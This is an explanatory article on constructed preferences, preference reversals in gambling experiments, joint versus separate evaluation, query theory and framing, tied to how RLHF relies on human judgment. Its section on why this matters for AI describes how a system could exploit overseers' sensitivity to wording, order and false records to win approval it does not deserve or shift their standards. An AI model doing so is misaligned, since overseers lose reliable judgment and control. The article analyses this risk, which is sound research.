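# Constructed preferences and choice blindness: how easily human judgment can be moved, and what that allows an AI to do

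## What it means for a preference to be constructed

A constructed preference is one that a person works out when asked, rather than one she already holds and recalls from memory. Psychologists have studied such preferences since the late 1960s, mostly by asking for the same preference in two equivalent ways, and the two answers often disagree. Later experiments found that people who receive a false record of their own choice frequently accept it and give reasons for a choice they didn't make, an effect called choice blindness. Both findings raise doubts about how firm human judgment is, which matters for artificial intelligence because developers use that judgment to train and correct AI systems.

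Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* preserves part of a recording from May 1968, in which Lichtenstein, a psychologist, questions a male college student who has just finished an experiment on gambling. The experiment gave him two bets. Bet A offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. The bets pay almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. Asked to pick one to play, he picked B all three times. But when he had to price each bet, he priced B at 400 points every time and A at 500, 650 and 550, reversing the preference he had shown when choosing.

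In the transcript, which Lichtenstein and Slovic later published, she points this out and he is not much bothered. He says he would take B every time because he could hardly lose, and he could not price it above 400 because that was the most it could pay. She then walks him through a money pump, a series of trades that each seem reasonable to him. He pays 550 points for Bet A, swaps it for Bet B, sells Bet B back for 401, and ends up with no bet and 149 fewer points. He grants that the pattern "ain't so good", but he can't fix it. He thinks it would be false to price A at 399, because he would not sell it for that, or to choose A, because he would not be happier playing it. Lichtenstein stops there, saying she has pushed him as far as she can "short of actually insulting you".

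### A stored ranking, or a judgment made on the spot

Classical economic theory assumes that a person has a ranking of all the options she might face, and that her choices reveal it. The ranking is complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z). Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, point out that the theory also assumes the values she assigns to options stay the same over time and across methods of measurement, vary smoothly, and are infinitely precise.

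Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed about 25 years of experiments and argued that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people build their preferences on the spot rather than read them off a "master list". They use whatever method suits the question. They may start from a salient number and adjust it, consider only the most important attribute, ignore what the options have in common, or reframe the problem until one option is clearly best. Slovic drew on Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), whose review, *Behavioral Decision Research*, centred on the constructive nature of judgment. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people construct preferences because they have too little processing capacity to weigh everything, so they use a strategy that fits the task.

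The student's own explanations show this. He defends his choice of B by talking about the chance of losing. He defends his price for A by saying that he had roughly a one in three chance of winning and that 550 is about a third, presumably of the 1,600-point prize. He leaves the possible loss of 150 points out of the pricing. He reasoned differently about the choice and the price, sensibly enough each time, and ranked the two bets in opposite orders.

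Weber and Johnson explain cases like this by proposing that people settle a preference through a series of memory queries, usually without noticing, and that the task sets the order of the queries. Someone choosing one of three CDs first looks for what she likes about each, while someone rejecting one first looks for faults. A homeowner naming a selling price thinks of the house's good features before its drawbacks, and a buyer may do the reverse. The order matters because recalling one set of considerations temporarily makes the competing set harder to recall. This view is more moderate than the phrase "constructed preferences" suggests. It holds that people have no fixed table of preferences to consult, but they don't start from nothing each time either, because their memories are real and fairly durable.

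*Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) borrows a comedian's example, the choice between cake and death, to argue that some preferences are stable and no psychologist's trick will change them, but that ordinary real-world decisions are less clear-cut. People disagree about how far construction extends partly because "constructed" has two meanings, which *Values and preferences* (2011) separates. If it means that a preference shifts with context, then all preferences are constructed, since context affects nearly every step of judgment. If it means that a person calculates the preference while choosing, then preferences are constructed to different degrees, depending on the person's goals, experience and cognitive limits. The second meaning is more useful here because it allows for preferences that a person has already worked out and can recall.

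### Two invariance conditions

Psychologists call a method of asking for a preference, such as choosing, pricing or rating, an elicitation procedure. If preferences are stored, equivalent procedures should give the same ranking (procedure invariance), and equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice (description invariance). Experiments can count against the stored view by showing that either prediction fails. Slovic compares procedure invariance to weighing. Two objects can be compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale, and if the instruments work, the same object turns out heavier either way.

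If a person's preferences are a stored ranking, choosing and pricing must agree. Let u(X) be how high option X stands in the ranking. A person choosing between A and B picks the one with the larger u. To price A, the person names the sum of money c(A) that ranks level with it, so that u(c(A)) = u(A), and prices B the same way. Since more money always ranks higher than less, c(A) is greater than c(B) exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). A stored ranking also guarantees description invariance, because the ranking is of options, not of their descriptions. A treatment that 90% of patients survive is the same treatment as one from which 10% die, so it has one place in the ranking.

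That last step has a problem, which Fisher (2023) discusses in *Description invariance*. People have imperfect knowledge and may not recognise two descriptions as equivalent. Someone who misses the equivalence makes no obvious error of rationality by answering differently. But her answer has still changed with the wording, and for anyone relying on the answer, that change is what matters.

A broken invariance condition does not by itself show that a preference is constructed, because a careless person with a stored ranking will sometimes contradict herself. But carelessness should not favour one direction so reliably; the student priced A above B on all three occasions and never chose it. A better defence of the stored picture is that a real ranking exists and one of the procedures measures it badly. Slovic opens his review with a joke about three baseball umpires that covers this possibility.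 One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first umpire's position corresponds to a biased reading of a real value, and preference reversals (ranking A above B under one way of asking and B above A under another) cannot quite refute it. But its defender must explain which procedure gives the true reading, and the student could not do so even with the contradiction spelled out for him. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring a constructed preference is closer to architecture than to archaeology, so the person who designs the question helps shape the answer.

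### Three different claims about malleability

"Preferences are malleable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Calling a preference constructed can mean that a person's answer depends on how the question is asked. Researchers test this by putting equivalent questions to the same people, or to randomly formed groups, and comparing the answers. A difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind over time. The student, for example, was so consistent that anyone who knew which question was coming could have predicted his answer.

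Calling a preference constructed can also mean that people accept a false record of their own answer. In these experiments, the researcher changes the answer rather than the question. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Johansson and colleagues secretly replaced the face a person had picked with the one she had turned down. People caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Such experiments have to rule out that people noticed the swap and politely said nothing, a problem that doesn't arise when a researcher compares two wordings of a question. A person who accepts the wrong face may also well pick the original one again if asked the next day.

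The most consequential reading is that people's later views change. To show this, a researcher has to measure those views again after a delay, with the manipulation no longer present, and compare them with the views of people who were never exposed to it. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply by decision researchers to criticism of their field, concedes that most studies in behavioural decision theory do not examine whether their effects persist. An exception is the marketing research by Morwitz and collaborators that Weber and Johnson cite, in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases over the following months by about a third.

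### Why this matters for AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its outputs. Annotators typically see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Since nobody can judge every output by hand, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgments.

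An overseer is a person whose judgments developers use to train, correct or approve an AI system, such as an annotator or an engineer who reviews an AI's work before it takes effect. This arrangement assumes that an overseer's approval tracks how good the work is. If her approval also depends on how a question is put, which option comes first or what she believes she said last week, a system with some control over those things could win approval it does not deserve. It could do so without intending to, because training on approval rewards whatever produces approval. If her judgments are sensitive to how she is asked, the system could get a favourable verdict on the case at hand. If she accepts false records of her judgments, it could misstate what she had already approved. If her preferences can be lastingly changed, it could shift the standard she applies next time. *Aligning to Illusions*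 states that RLHF as developers practise it treats judgments as independent of the method of asking, which amounts to assuming that both invariance conditions hold. How much this matters depends on the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise current practice in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but grant that annotators probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better than the other. They expect trouble with judgments about harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support, which safety training also relies on.

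### How to read the numbers

How much an AI could influence people's judgments this way depends on how large the effects are. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report the difference in percentage points. If 30% of one group agree and 45% of another, the effect is 15 percentage points. The same result is also a relative increase of 50%, which sounds bigger. The increase of "about a third" in computer purchases above is a relative figure, so if 3 people in 100 would have bought a computer anyway, it means one extra buyer in 100.

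When the outcome is a score on a scale, the usual measure of an effect's size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and a manipulation moves the average by 10 points, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average person in the treated group above about 69% of the untreated group, and a d of 0.2 puts her above about 58%. With no effect, she would be above 50%. Because d compares averages, it doesn't show how many people moved. A 10-point shift could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50, which are very different situations for somebody worried about a particular overseer.

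Published effect sizes also tend to be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to submit studies that found an effect, and journals are more likely to print them. Suppose the true effect is a d of 0.2 and many laboratories test it with 20 people in each group. Estimates from groups that small vary a lot by chance, and a result passes the usual test of statistical significance only if the estimated d is about 0.64 or more. If journals print only significant results, every published study that finds the effect in the right direction overstates it at least threefold, even if no one cheated. With 400 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.14, most of the studies pass it, and the average published estimate is close to the true effect. So when a large replication whose authors committed in advance to publishing whatever they found disagrees with a set of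 small positive studies about the size of an effect, the replication is usually more credible.

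## How the form of a question changes the answer

### A likely small win against an unlikely large one

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments. The student in the 1968 interview, who kept choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other, took part in the last of them. Each experiment used pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal average payoffs. In each pair, the safe bet made a modest win very likely, and the long shot offered a smaller chance of a much bigger win.

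In one of their pairs, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. A bet's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That is $3.95 for the safe bet (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). Someone who cares only about the average has almost no reason to prefer either. Someone who dislikes risk should choose the safe bet and also price it higher.

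In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal (choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher) followed only 6% of long-shot choices. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were just as high when they later reversed as when they stayed consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

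Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answering could explain preference reversals. They supposed that people have one true ranking and sometimes report it wrongly, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If p is the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, the observed frequencies of the four possible answer patterns determine p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. In all three experiments the result was above 0.25, so no value of p fits. Even at p = 0.5, the closest the model can get, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers. The model assumes that errors are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers, and a more flexible account of noise could produce some of the asymmetry.

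The size of the effect depended a good deal on whether students priced the bets as buyers or sellers. In the second experiment they named the most they would pay to play a bet, instead of the least they would accept for it, and reversals after choosing the safe bet fell to 51%. Sellers in the first experiment had priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value on average, while buyers in the second priced them 4 cents below. Much of the original effect therefore came from people asking high prices for bets they imagined owning.

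### Real money, a casino and two sceptical economists

The third experiment used real bets, which gave participants more reason to think hard than imaginary ones, and a selling procedure that rewards honesty. The seller names a price, and a spin of a roulette wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer; otherwise she plays the bet. If she asks for more than the bet is worth to her, she may miss an offer she would have liked, and if she asks for less, she may have to accept one she dislikes. Fourteen men made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final one. They still reversed after 56% of their safe-bet choices. Afterwards the experimenters tried to talk 11 of them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how the money pump would drain their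 points. Two refused, insisting that their original answers were how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), which a journal published the following year. A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks. Forty-four people, including seven dealers, finished at least one game with their own money. Each game took one to four hours. After choosing the safe bet, they reversed their preference 81% of the time. Nobody bought chips worth more than 25 cents, but the largest loss was $82.75.

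The casino game also included unfavourable bets, each the mirror image of a favourable one. These help to rule out the explanation that people name high prices because they enjoy playing and want to keep their tickets. That habit would have worked against the reversal predicted for unfavourable bets, in which people offer too much to get rid of the long shot because it carries a big possible loss. Yet when players had chosen the long shot as the less bad bet, they priced it as the worse one 76% of the time. The evidence here is somewhat weaker because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the responses to unfavourable pairs, mostly cases in which a player treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth avoiding.

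Many economists remained unconvinced. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that their abstract describes as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) considers more than a dozen ways the effect might be an artefact, including weak incentives, confusion, indifference, and students behaving oddly because they expect psychologists to deceive them. Students paid a flat fee still reversed after 71 of 127 safe-bet choices (56%), and those playing for real money reversed after 69 of 99 (70%).

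Incentives made almost no difference to how common reversals were. Reversals made up 27% of all answers when students got a flat fee and 25% when they played for real money. People often cite the earlier figures as evidence that incentives make reversals worse, but those are percentages of safe-bet choices, and they rose because students playing for money chose the safe bet less often.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher (share of safe-bet choices) | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher (share of long-shot choices) | Reversals in the predicted direction (share of all answers) |
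|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% | 43% |
| Same paper, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Same paper, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% | 32% |
| Las Vegas casino, favourable bets | 81% | 10% | 38% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 56% | 16% | 27% |
| Grether and Plott, real money | 70% | 13% | 25% |

The last column is the best guide to how often changing the question would change someone's ranking. For pairs designed to produce reversals, it ranges from about a quarter of answers to a little over two fifths.

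### Whether the choice or the price goes wrong

A reversal could arise in two ways. A person's choices might be intransitive, so that she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of cash, and that cash to the safe bet, which leaves no consistent ranking. Or her choices might be consistent with each other but not with her prices, which would be a failure of procedure invariance. Economists had also objected that the selling procedure guarantees honest prices only if people obey certain axioms of expected utility theory, such as the reduction axiom, which treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to one lottery with the same overall odds. Someone who breaks those axioms could report a misleading price even if her preferences were consistent.

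Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations. To deal with the technical objection, they used the prices only to rank the bets, so a participant would play whichever bet in a pair she had priced higher. To separate the other two explanations, they added a fixed sum of cash to each pair and had people choose between the cash and each bet. They then examined the reversals in which the cash fell between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $3, and the cash is $5. By her prices, she should take the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet. Her actual choices against the cash show which explanation fits.

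| Long shot or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Intransitive choices | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Price of the long shot too high | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet too low | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices out of line | 18.4% |

So intransitivity accounted for a tenth of these reversals, and overpricing the long shot contributed to 84%. This was evidence against regret theory, which allows intransitive preferences and explains reversals by supposing that people anticipate how they would feel about the option they passed up.

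The result also gives some support to the view that preferences are stable. The prices were "too high" only compared with the person's own choices, and those choices were mostly consistent with each other. Someone who believes that people have a stored ranking can therefore argue that choosing reveals it and pricing distorts it. But the choices were all made in response to the same kind of question, so this test would not detect something that pushed them all in the same direction.

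### Why a price favours the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment tends to be crude. Some of their participants subtracted a constant from the prize, which would price the $16 long shot $12 above the $4 safe bet. Others multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss. This method prices the safe bet at 0.99 × $4 = $3.96, almost exactly its expected value, but the long shot at 0.33 × $16 = $5.28, which is $1.34 too much. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting number, and can compare the two chances of winning and the two possible losses directly.

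Their second experiment is a good test of this account because it used 49 pairs of bets with varying prizes and losses. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The more the long shot's loss exceeded the safe bet's, the more people chose the safe bet (0.82), with no corresponding effect on their prices.

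Psychologists later generalised the idea as scale compatibility: a feature of an option counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. A bet's prize is a sum of money, so it counts for more when people price the bet than when they choose between bets. Tversky and colleagues found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people chose a smaller, earlier payment over a larger, later one, yet put a higher price on the later one. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested in their casino report that juries might lean too heavily on the amount a plaintiff requests, since the award is also a sum of money.

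Scale compatibility is one case of contingent weighting, a more general model that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic presented in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In its simplest form, the model gives an option with two features, valued x and y, a score of a·x + b·y, where the weights a and b depend on the task. If the ratio a/b stayed the same across tasks, equivalent procedures would always produce the same ranking. When the ratio changes, the ranking of two options can reverse if each is better on one feature.

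One of their problems involved road safety in a country where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. One programme would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million; the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Another group did a matching task, in which they saw the same table with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote that the programme saving more lives should cost $40 million would, by implication, prefer the other programme if the cost were $55 million. Only 4% gave figures that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Saving the extra 70 lives cost $43 million, or about $614,000 each, so most of the first group accepted a price per life that almost everyone in the second implicitly rejected.

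Scale compatibility with money can't explain this alone, because people also favour lives more in choice than in matching when they match on quantities other than money. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. People give the more important feature more weight when choosing than when matching, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is an easy way to settle and justify a choice. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the finding to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the main feature more when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Rating scales gave results in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests that telling options apart draws attention to the main feature, while making them equal draws attention to the trade-off.

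### One at a time or side by side

A participant in the 1971 experiments explained his reversal differently, saying that his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". His explanation is plausible because in the standard design people choose between two bets shown together but price each one separately, so the number of options in view changes along with the kind of answer.

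Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, reviewed studies comparing joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, with separate evaluation, in which they see one alone. In the first demonstration, people judged two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

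In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. The question stayed the same, but some students saw two dictionaries and others saw only one. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger and $19 for the smaller. Among those who saw only one, the offers averaged $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Because different students saw the dictionaries in each condition, the preference could reverse without any student contradicting herself.

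Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Most students have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When students see the two dictionaries together, they learn that 20,000 is comparatively good, and the number of entries starts to matter. The same thing happened when students set salaries for programmers. Those who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with high grades ($32,700 against $26,800), since they knew how to interpret grades. Those who saw both offered slightly more to the candidate with lower grades, who had written 70 programs in an obscure language while the other had written 10 ($33,200 against $31,200).

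In each experiment, the result was weaker in one of the two conditions. The separate offers for the dictionaries and the joint salaries for the programmers each differed by an amount that chance could plausibly produce (p of about 0.1). Both studies give very strong evidence that preferences shift between the conditions, but weaker evidence that they fully reverse.

The hypothesis predicts how background information changes a judgment. Take two business school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590, each seen by a different assessor. If the assessors know only that higher scores are better, both applicants should get about the same rating. If they know that the average is 600, the first applicant should look good and the second bad. If the average is 500, both should look good. If they know the range, the 20-point gap should matter more when scores run from 550 to 650 than when they run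 from 400 to 800. Whoever supplies the background figure can therefore change the rating without saying anything false about the applicants.

Comparing options side by side improves some judgments. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets recognised that the larger one was better. It is less clear that comparison helps in the neighbour dispute. It draws attention to the extra $100, but a person who accepts the settlement will live with only that outcome and may well go on resenting the neighbour's $800. The format also matters for AI training, since annotators who score outputs one at a time may rank them differently from annotators who compare them in pairs.

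### The order in which reasons come to mind

Scale compatibility and evaluability explain which features gain weight. Query theory, the account of memory that Weber and Johnson used for house prices and CDs, explains more about how this happens as a person deliberates. In this theory, the reasons a person looks for first make the opposing ones harder to recall.

In *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan studied the endowment effect. People who have just received a coffee mug typically demand about twice as much money to give it up as people without one require to choose cash over a mug. The usual explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. Johnson and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts as they worked out a value. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while people without one tended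 to think first of reasons to prefer the money. The listed thoughts predicted the values people gave.

That correlation alone is weak evidence, because people might settle on a value first and then think of reasons for it. There is better evidence from experiments in which owners and non-owners had to list their thoughts in the order that came naturally to the other group, which made the gap between them disappear. Changing the order could also produce a similar gap among people who didn't own the item.

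Elke Weber and colleagues reported a similar result about patience in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007). People demand more to delay a reward than they are willing to give up to receive it sooner. When asked about a delay, they think first of reasons to have the reward now, and when asked about speeding it up, they think first of reasons to wait. The difference shrank when people were told to list their reasons in the opposite order. That instruction may also hint at the expected answer, which these experiments can't fully rule out. Still, they suggest that someone can change a person's judgment without giving her any new information, by deciding which of her own reasons she thinks of first.

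### Whether practice uncovers a stable preference

Plott drew a different lesson from two decades of such experiments. His discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, holds that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what those preferences imply in an unfamiliar setting. At first, he argued, they respond impulsively and with little grasp of the task. With repeated decisions, real incentives and feedback, their behaviour becomes more consistent and begins to reflect what they want. Later they also learn to take into account that other people are behaving sensibly.

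On Plott's view, the subjects in the standard reversal experiment are beginners. They are students who price unfamiliar bets by an odd procedure, and the experiment ends before they can learn from the results. A seller who overprices a long shot rarely finds out. The finding that choices are mostly transitive fits this view rather well, because it suggests that people are competent at choosing, the more familiar task, but need practice at pricing.

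Some evidence supports him directly. As Collins and James (2015) note, reversals persisted whatever Grether and Plott varied, but a later experiment reduced them. In that experiment, reported in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), people priced bets in repeated auctions and saw the market price after each round. Within five rounds, the usual surplus of reversals in the predicted direction had largely disappeared.

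Chu and Chu (1990) ran the money pump as a real series of trades, taking money from people who reversed. About three rounds of losses were enough to stop most participants from reversing. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality Spillovers*, found that this effect could carry over to hypothetical choices where nobody was exploiting the participants. People mostly corrected themselves by lowering their price for the long shot, as one would expect if the price had been the faulty answer. In an earlier study by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), exploiting people's reversals made the gaps between their prices smaller but did not make reversals much rarer.

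John List tested whether people with years of trading practice also show the endowment effect. At a sports card show, he gave each participant one of two collectors' items of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half the participants should therefore have wanted to trade. About 45% of professional dealers did, but only 23% of ordinary visitors did, which is the endowment effect again. Among the visitors, those who traded often at such shows swapped 47% of the time, and those who traded little swapped 7% of the time.

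In a 2011 experiment, List assigned market experience at random, and the people who received it became more willing to trade. This is fairly good evidence that experience itself has an effect, and that dealers are not just people who already clung less to their possessions. But experience doesn't necessarily make people consistent in general. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005) compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and found that the professionals were more prone to myopic loss aversion, in which frequently checking results makes people too afraid of short-term losses.

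Laboratory studies of the endowment effect had similarly mixed results. Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave participants thorough training, paid practice and anonymity, and the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries in the same sessions, with the same training. If misunderstanding alone caused the gap, the training should have removed it for lotteries too.

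A deeper objection is that becoming consistent is different from discovering a preference. A person who has lost money to a money pump three times has good reason to make her answers agree, and she can do so even if she never had an underlying ranking. One way to tell the difference is to give people different market experiences and compare the values they end up with, which should be the same if they are discovering a preference. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that in repeated auctions, people's bids for a lottery moved towards the previous round's market price. The participants seemed to be learning from the price what the lottery ought to be worth to them. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) reported that market experience removed the standard reversal and then, under some kinds of feedback, produced reversals in the opposite direction.

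The evidence favours Plott's view for familiar goods that people trade often and whose value they can check by owning them. For lotteries and other things that people rarely encounter, it favours the view that preferences are constructed, since the feedback that makes people's choices consistent also influences which preferences they settle on. An annotator judging an AI's answer to a medical or political question is usually closer to the second case, because no market penalises contradictory ratings and she seldom learns whether the answer she approved turned out well.

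## Framing, anchors and defaults

The reversals in the previous section mostly came from asking people for a different kind of answer. Framing, anchoring and defaults can change people's answers even when they are asked for the same kind. A frame is one of several equivalent ways to present the same options, an anchor is a number that people consider before giving their own, and a default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Each effect has a famous founding experiment, but some have held up much better than others in later tests.

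### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programs A and C are the same, and so are B and D. But 72% of students chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and only 22% when they read about deaths.

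Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before. The reference point is 600 deaths when the options are described as lives saved, and no deaths when they are described as lives lost. If, for illustration, the size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives, saving 200 people is a gain of 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is a gain of 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so the sure option looks better. When the same options are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

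Either answer to the disease problem is reasonable, since the programmes have equal expected results, but another of their problems has a wrong answer. People made two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were picked together by 73% of people. This pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% picked, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the totals already worked out, all of them chose the better pair.

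### How framing has held up

In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the disease problem as part of a project covering 36 samples and 6,344 people (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, but about half as large as in the original 1981 study (a d of 0.60 against 1.13). Their test statistics imply a shift of a little under 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The results were almost the same whether people took part online or in a laboratory, and whether they were in the United States or elsewhere.

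The same project found a much larger effect for a survey question from 1941. In the original survey, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a d of 1.96 for this change of verb, three times the original estimate. The two questions are logically equivalent, but "forbid" does sound harsher than "not allow".

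The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test framing with a disease that people were living with. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about relaxing COVID restrictions. Responses to the two frames differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the gain version described saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 harder to overlook. But Gaines also collected 11 estimates from other experiments run that year. Most were at least as large as the estimate from the 36 samples, though none matched the 1981 result, so a realistic and urgent topic doesn't reliably protect people from framing. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) reports that skill with numbers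 doesn't reliably protect them either.

### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

In the disease problem, the sure option "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel argued that most readers take it to mean at least 200, and take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If they do, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, and it makes sense to choose differently. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the frames shrank from 32 percentage points to 16.

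But Mandel had only about 38 people in each group, so a reduction of that size could easily be chance. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" included. A colleague of theirs who used the same word in his classes had seen 63% of students choose the sure option in one frame and 25% in the other.

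Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of every outcome. Earlier studies, most of them small, found that the framing effect then disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) compared 81 variants of the problem and found that some of the effect remained, although its test of complete descriptions included only 97 people. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives some of the results, with the descriptions worded for the 600-person disease problem.

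| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 23.8% |
| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 47.5% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 25.0% |
| 200 do not die, 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | 34.9% |
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11.3% |
| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |
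| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | 82.3% |

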